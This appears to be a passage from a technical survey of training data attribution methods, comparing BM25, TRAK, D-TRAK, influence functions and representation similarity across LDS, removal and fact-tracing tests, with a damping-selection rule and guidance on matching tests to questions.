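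BM25 is better than gradient methods at finding passages that state a fact, but the best gradient methods find passages that affect the model's answer more when a tester removes them or trains on them again. Representation similarity also does well on some tests and poorly on others. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* reports that earlier representation-similarity methods had low LDS values on Qwen2.5-0.5B across four datasets, but representation similarity found unsafe examples almost perfectly in one *DATE-LM* setting. Similar activations can identify examples of the same kind, which is enough for filtering, but they are weak evidence of how much each example changed the output.

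A single paper can use both standards for one method. *FrED* (Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues, 2026) ranks training examples by similarity to the output and adjusts the ranking with a graph of background knowledge, without using the model's weights. For generated art, the paper reports that this method beat other similarity methods on the LDS and closed much of the gap to gradient methods. Retraining weather models would have taken too much compute, so the paper instead tests whether the method retrieves past events from the right region for a flood forecast. Success on this test shows that the events are relevant precedents, but not that they shaped the forecast.

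### Redundancy and word overlap

Ten documents that state the same fact can have four different correct treatments. Suppose a model learns the fact if it trains on at least one of them:

- In a leave-one-out test, every document has an effect of zero.
- On random halves, at least one document is present in all but about one draw in 1,000, so the output hardly varies and the LDS has almost nothing to rank.
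- In a removal test, deleting all ten makes the model lose the fact.
- In a fact-tracing test, all ten are correct answers.

A method that reports exact leave-one-out effects would give all ten documents a score of zero and fail the removal and fact-tracing tests, while a text search would pass both. Tailor and colleagues designed InfoGain to avoid counting near-duplicates repeatedly. This should help when a developer wants a small, varied training set, but it could lower the method's score on a benchmark that requires finding every copy.

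Word overlap can also decide the ranking. BM25 did well on *DATE-LM*'s ordinary facts but fell behind several gradient methods on the altered facts. The number of candidates matters too. TRAK lost nearly all of its MRR when Chang and colleagues ranked the full set of sentences instead of a small sample.

### Settings and how to choose them

*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* measured how much a method's LDS depends on its settings. The study covers influence functions, TracIn, TRAK and LoGra on a small MNIST network, a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-2 and GPT-2 trained on WikiText-2. It varied one or two settings at a time, left the others at the original papers' values and used 50 retrained models for each LDS. These were the main findings:

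- Raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of one influence function.
- Gradients from a checkpoint after five epochs gave the best LDS on the MNIST network but a poor one on the ResNet-9.
- TRAK did badly with longer compressed gradients (8,192 numbers each) when the damping was low. With enough damping, the longer gradients gave a higher LDS than shorter ones. The *TRAK* paper had left the fall in LDS at longer lengths unexplained.
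- Taking gradients from a later checkpoint sometimes lowered the LDS, which the study leaves unexplained.

A threefold change is larger than the gap between TRAK and datamodels in the 2023 CIFAR-10 comparison (0.271 versus 0.199). A developer who tunes a new method but runs the older ones at their default settings could therefore create a lead that disappears when all the methods are tuned.

The study proposes a way to choose the damping λ without retraining, using only the model trained on the full data. The influence function it analyses is, up to sign,

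gᵀ(F + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where g is the gradient of the query's output and F is the average of ∇L(z)∇L(z)ᵀ over the training examples. The study shows, under technical assumptions, that raising λ from near zero raises a Pearson version of the LDS. It then derives a condition that guarantees the LDS is still rising. A quantity that depends on retrained models must be larger than

ξ = t₂/√(t₁t₃), where tₖ = gᵀ(F + λI)⁻ᵏFg.

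ξ lies between 0 and 1 and can be computed without retraining. The study replaces the unknown quantity with 0.5 and picks the λ whose average ξ over a set of queries is closest to 0.5.

For example, suppose g has a component of 1 in a direction where F has an eigenvalue of 1, and a component of 0.1 in a direction where the eigenvalue is 0.0001. Without damping, the inverse multiplies the smaller component by 10,000, so that direction dominates the scores. The values of ξ are 0.07 for λ = 0.001, 0.71 for λ = 0.01 and 1.00 for λ = 0.1, and the rule gives λ = 0.01.

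The study tested the rule on six combinations of model, dataset and gradient compression, from logistic regression to a music generator. The chosen λ generally gave a much higher LDS than no damping and was often close to the best value. The rule also worked for TRAK, while setting λ to a fixed quantile of F's eigenvalues did not work consistently. The threshold of 0.5 is an empirical choice, and 0.4 and 0.6 did about as well.

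The rule covers one setting and is meant only to improve the LDS. Settings that suit the LDS may not suit other tests. For example, a factor in TRAK's formula that raised its LDS on CIFAR-2 ruined its search for facts in CATT.

Methods also differ in how much tuning they need. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that TRAK and D-TRAK often failed completely when the damping was too small, while their EK-FAC influence function worked reasonably well at any sufficiently small value. They report results for both the best damping and a default, and the default results are the fairer guide for someone who can't retrain models to tune a method.

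### Choosing the wrong function on purpose

Rankings depend on more than settings, because a method can also score higher when it explains the wrong function. Zheng, Pang and colleagues found this while adapting TRAK to image generators (*Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, 2023).

A diffusion model learns to predict the noise that the developer has added to an image. If ε is the added noise and ε_θ is the prediction, the training loss is the average of ‖ε_θ − ε‖² over many noise levels, called timesteps. Zheng and colleagues used this loss as the model output function, so the natural choice for TRAK is the gradient of the same loss. They got a higher LDS from gradients of other functions, including ‖ε_θ‖², which ignores the true noise. They adopted that version as D-TRAK. These are LDS values for a generator trained on CIFAR-2, with gradients averaged over 10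 or 1,000 timesteps:

| Function whose gradient the method uses | Held-out images, 10 | Held-out images, 1,000 | Generated images, 10 | Generated images, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss (TRAK) | 0.107 | 0.224 | 0.051 | 0.155 |
| ‖ε_θ‖² (D-TRAK) | 0.248 | 0.324 | 0.162 | 0.239 |
| Average of the predicted noise | 0.249 | 0.304 | 0.168 | 0.215 |

D-TRAK also did better than TRAK in a removal test. Zheng and colleagues deleted the 1,000 training images each method ranked highest for a generated image, retrained the model, and generated the image again from the same random seed. Over 60 generated images on CIFAR-2, the median distance between the old and new versions was 8.97 for D-TRAK and 5.90 for TRAK.

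D-TRAK's lead over TRAK depends partly on the checkpoint. D-TRAK did best with the final model and TRAK with an earlier checkpoint. On ArtBench-2, a set of paintings in two styles, TRAK reached an LDS comparable to D-TRAK's with its best checkpoint and 1,000 timesteps. Zheng and colleagues fairly object that this would take an unrealistic amount of compute, but the size of D-TRAK's lead still depends on the compute budget.

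They had no theory to explain the result, but the gradients offer a clue:

∇‖ε_θ − ε‖² = 2(ε_θ − ε)ᵀ∇ε_θ and ∇‖ε_θ‖² = 2ε_θᵀ∇ε_θ.

Both contain ∇ε_θ, which describes how the network's predictions change with its parameters. The loss gradient multiplies it by the prediction error, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that this loses information. The cross-entropy gradient has a similar weakness, since it shrinks as a language model learns a token.

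Mlodozeniec and colleagues later offered a partial explanation. TRAK and D-TRAK approximate the Hessian with products of the same gradients used for the scores, so replacing the loss also changes the Hessian approximation. A better-founded approximation treats only the network as linear and keeps the exact curvature of the loss. The true noise ε drops out of this approximation, so replacing the loss would not change it. With this approximation and the gradient of the actual loss, their influence function had a higher LDS than D-TRAK in every setting where the loss was the output to explain. This suggests that D-TRAK's advantage came partly from compensating for a poor Hessian approximation.

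However, in some of their own experiments, the gradient of a different function predicted the output better than the output's own gradient did. When the output was the ELBO, a bound on the probability that the model generates an image, the gradient of the training loss gave a higher LDS than the gradient of the ELBO. Gradients at noisier timesteps also sometimes predicted the loss at a less noisy timestep better than that timestep's own gradients did.

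Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* that the loss is the wrong target, because a change in loss doesn't necessarily reflect a change in what the model generates. They instead define influence as the expected squared change in the network's predictions around the generated image, so the target no longer includes the prediction error. This may help explain why D-TRAK works, since it also leaves out the true noise.

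Liu and colleagues list five differences between their method, D-TRAK and other gradient methods for diffusion models:

- the function whose gradient they take;
- whether the query and the training examples get the same noise;
- how they normalize gradients;
- which correction factors they keep;
- how they approximate curvature.

A comparison between two named methods can therefore change five things at once, and its result doesn't show which one mattered.

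The optimizer that a formula assumes is another such choice. In the 2026 study of trajectory methods by Deng and colleagues, the SGD formula had a correlation of 0.715 with retraining, and the AdamW formula 0.786, on a small MNIST network at a learning rate of 0.00001. At a learning rate of 0.001, the correlations were 0.075 and 0.205. Someone who tested only the low learning rate might conclude that the choice of formula hardly matters.

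### Papers whose own tests disagree

Several papers contain conflicting rankings, listed here from best to worst:

| Source | Ranking on one test | Ranking on another |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Finding sentences that state a fact: Gecko, BM25, TrackStar, TRAK | Tail-patch: TrackStar, BM25, Gecko, TRAK |
| Yu and colleagues | Share of labelled sources found: BM25, EK-FAC, TRAK, gradient dot product | Fall in accuracy after removal: EK-FAC, BM25, TRAK, gradient dot product |
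| *DATE-LM*, altered facts | MRR: LESS, Grad-Cos, representation similarity, BM25, Grad-Dot | Removal: Grad-Cos, representation similarity, LESS, BM25, Grad-Dot |
| Jiang and colleagues | Finding wrong labels: Data-OOB, Data Shapley, AME | Removing the best examples first: Data Shapley and AME, then Data-OOB |
| Zheng and colleagues | LDS on CIFAR-10: CLIP similarity (0.034), pixel similarity (0.027), TracIn (0.010) | LDS on ArtBench-2: TracIn (0.178), CLIP similarity (0.086), pixel similarity (0.026) |

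Some of these reversals are stronger evidence than others. The top three MRR values in *DATE-LM* are within 0.03 of each other, so their order could be noise. The reversal between Gecko and TrackStar is much larger.

Zheng and colleagues' results are unusual because the ranking changed while the metric stayed the same. They trained the CIFAR-10 generator from random parameters but fine-tuned Stable Diffusion for ArtBench-2, so either the images or the training could explain the change. The number of timesteps also affected the ranking. For generated ArtBench-2 images, TracIn scored below CLIP similarity with 10 timesteps (0.064 to 0.087) and above it with 100 (0.139 to 0.087).

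### Which test fits which question

A tester can avoid many of these conflicts by choosing the test after deciding what the scores are for:

- **Would this model have answered differently without this document?** Delete the document and its copies, then repeat the training run with the same initial parameters and data order.
- **How would the training procedure respond to a different mix of data?** Use the LDS, averaged over seeds, with a subset fraction close to the planned change.
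- **Which examples does this answer depend on?** Delete the top-ranked examples at several values of k, and compare the result with deleting random examples of the same class or topic.
- **Which examples taught the model an unwanted behavior?** Plant a similar behavior, and include harmless examples that look like the planted ones.
- **Does any document support this claim?** Use labelled passages, with BM25 as a baseline.
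- **Would more training on these passages change the model?** Use the tail-patch score.
- **Which data should a developer train on next?** Train on the selected data, and give simpler selection methods the same total compute.
- **How much should each contributor receive?** Compare the predicted and measured effects of removing each contributor's whole dataset. The LDS isn't enough, because adding a large constant to every score leaves it unchanged but moves the payments towards an equal amount per example.
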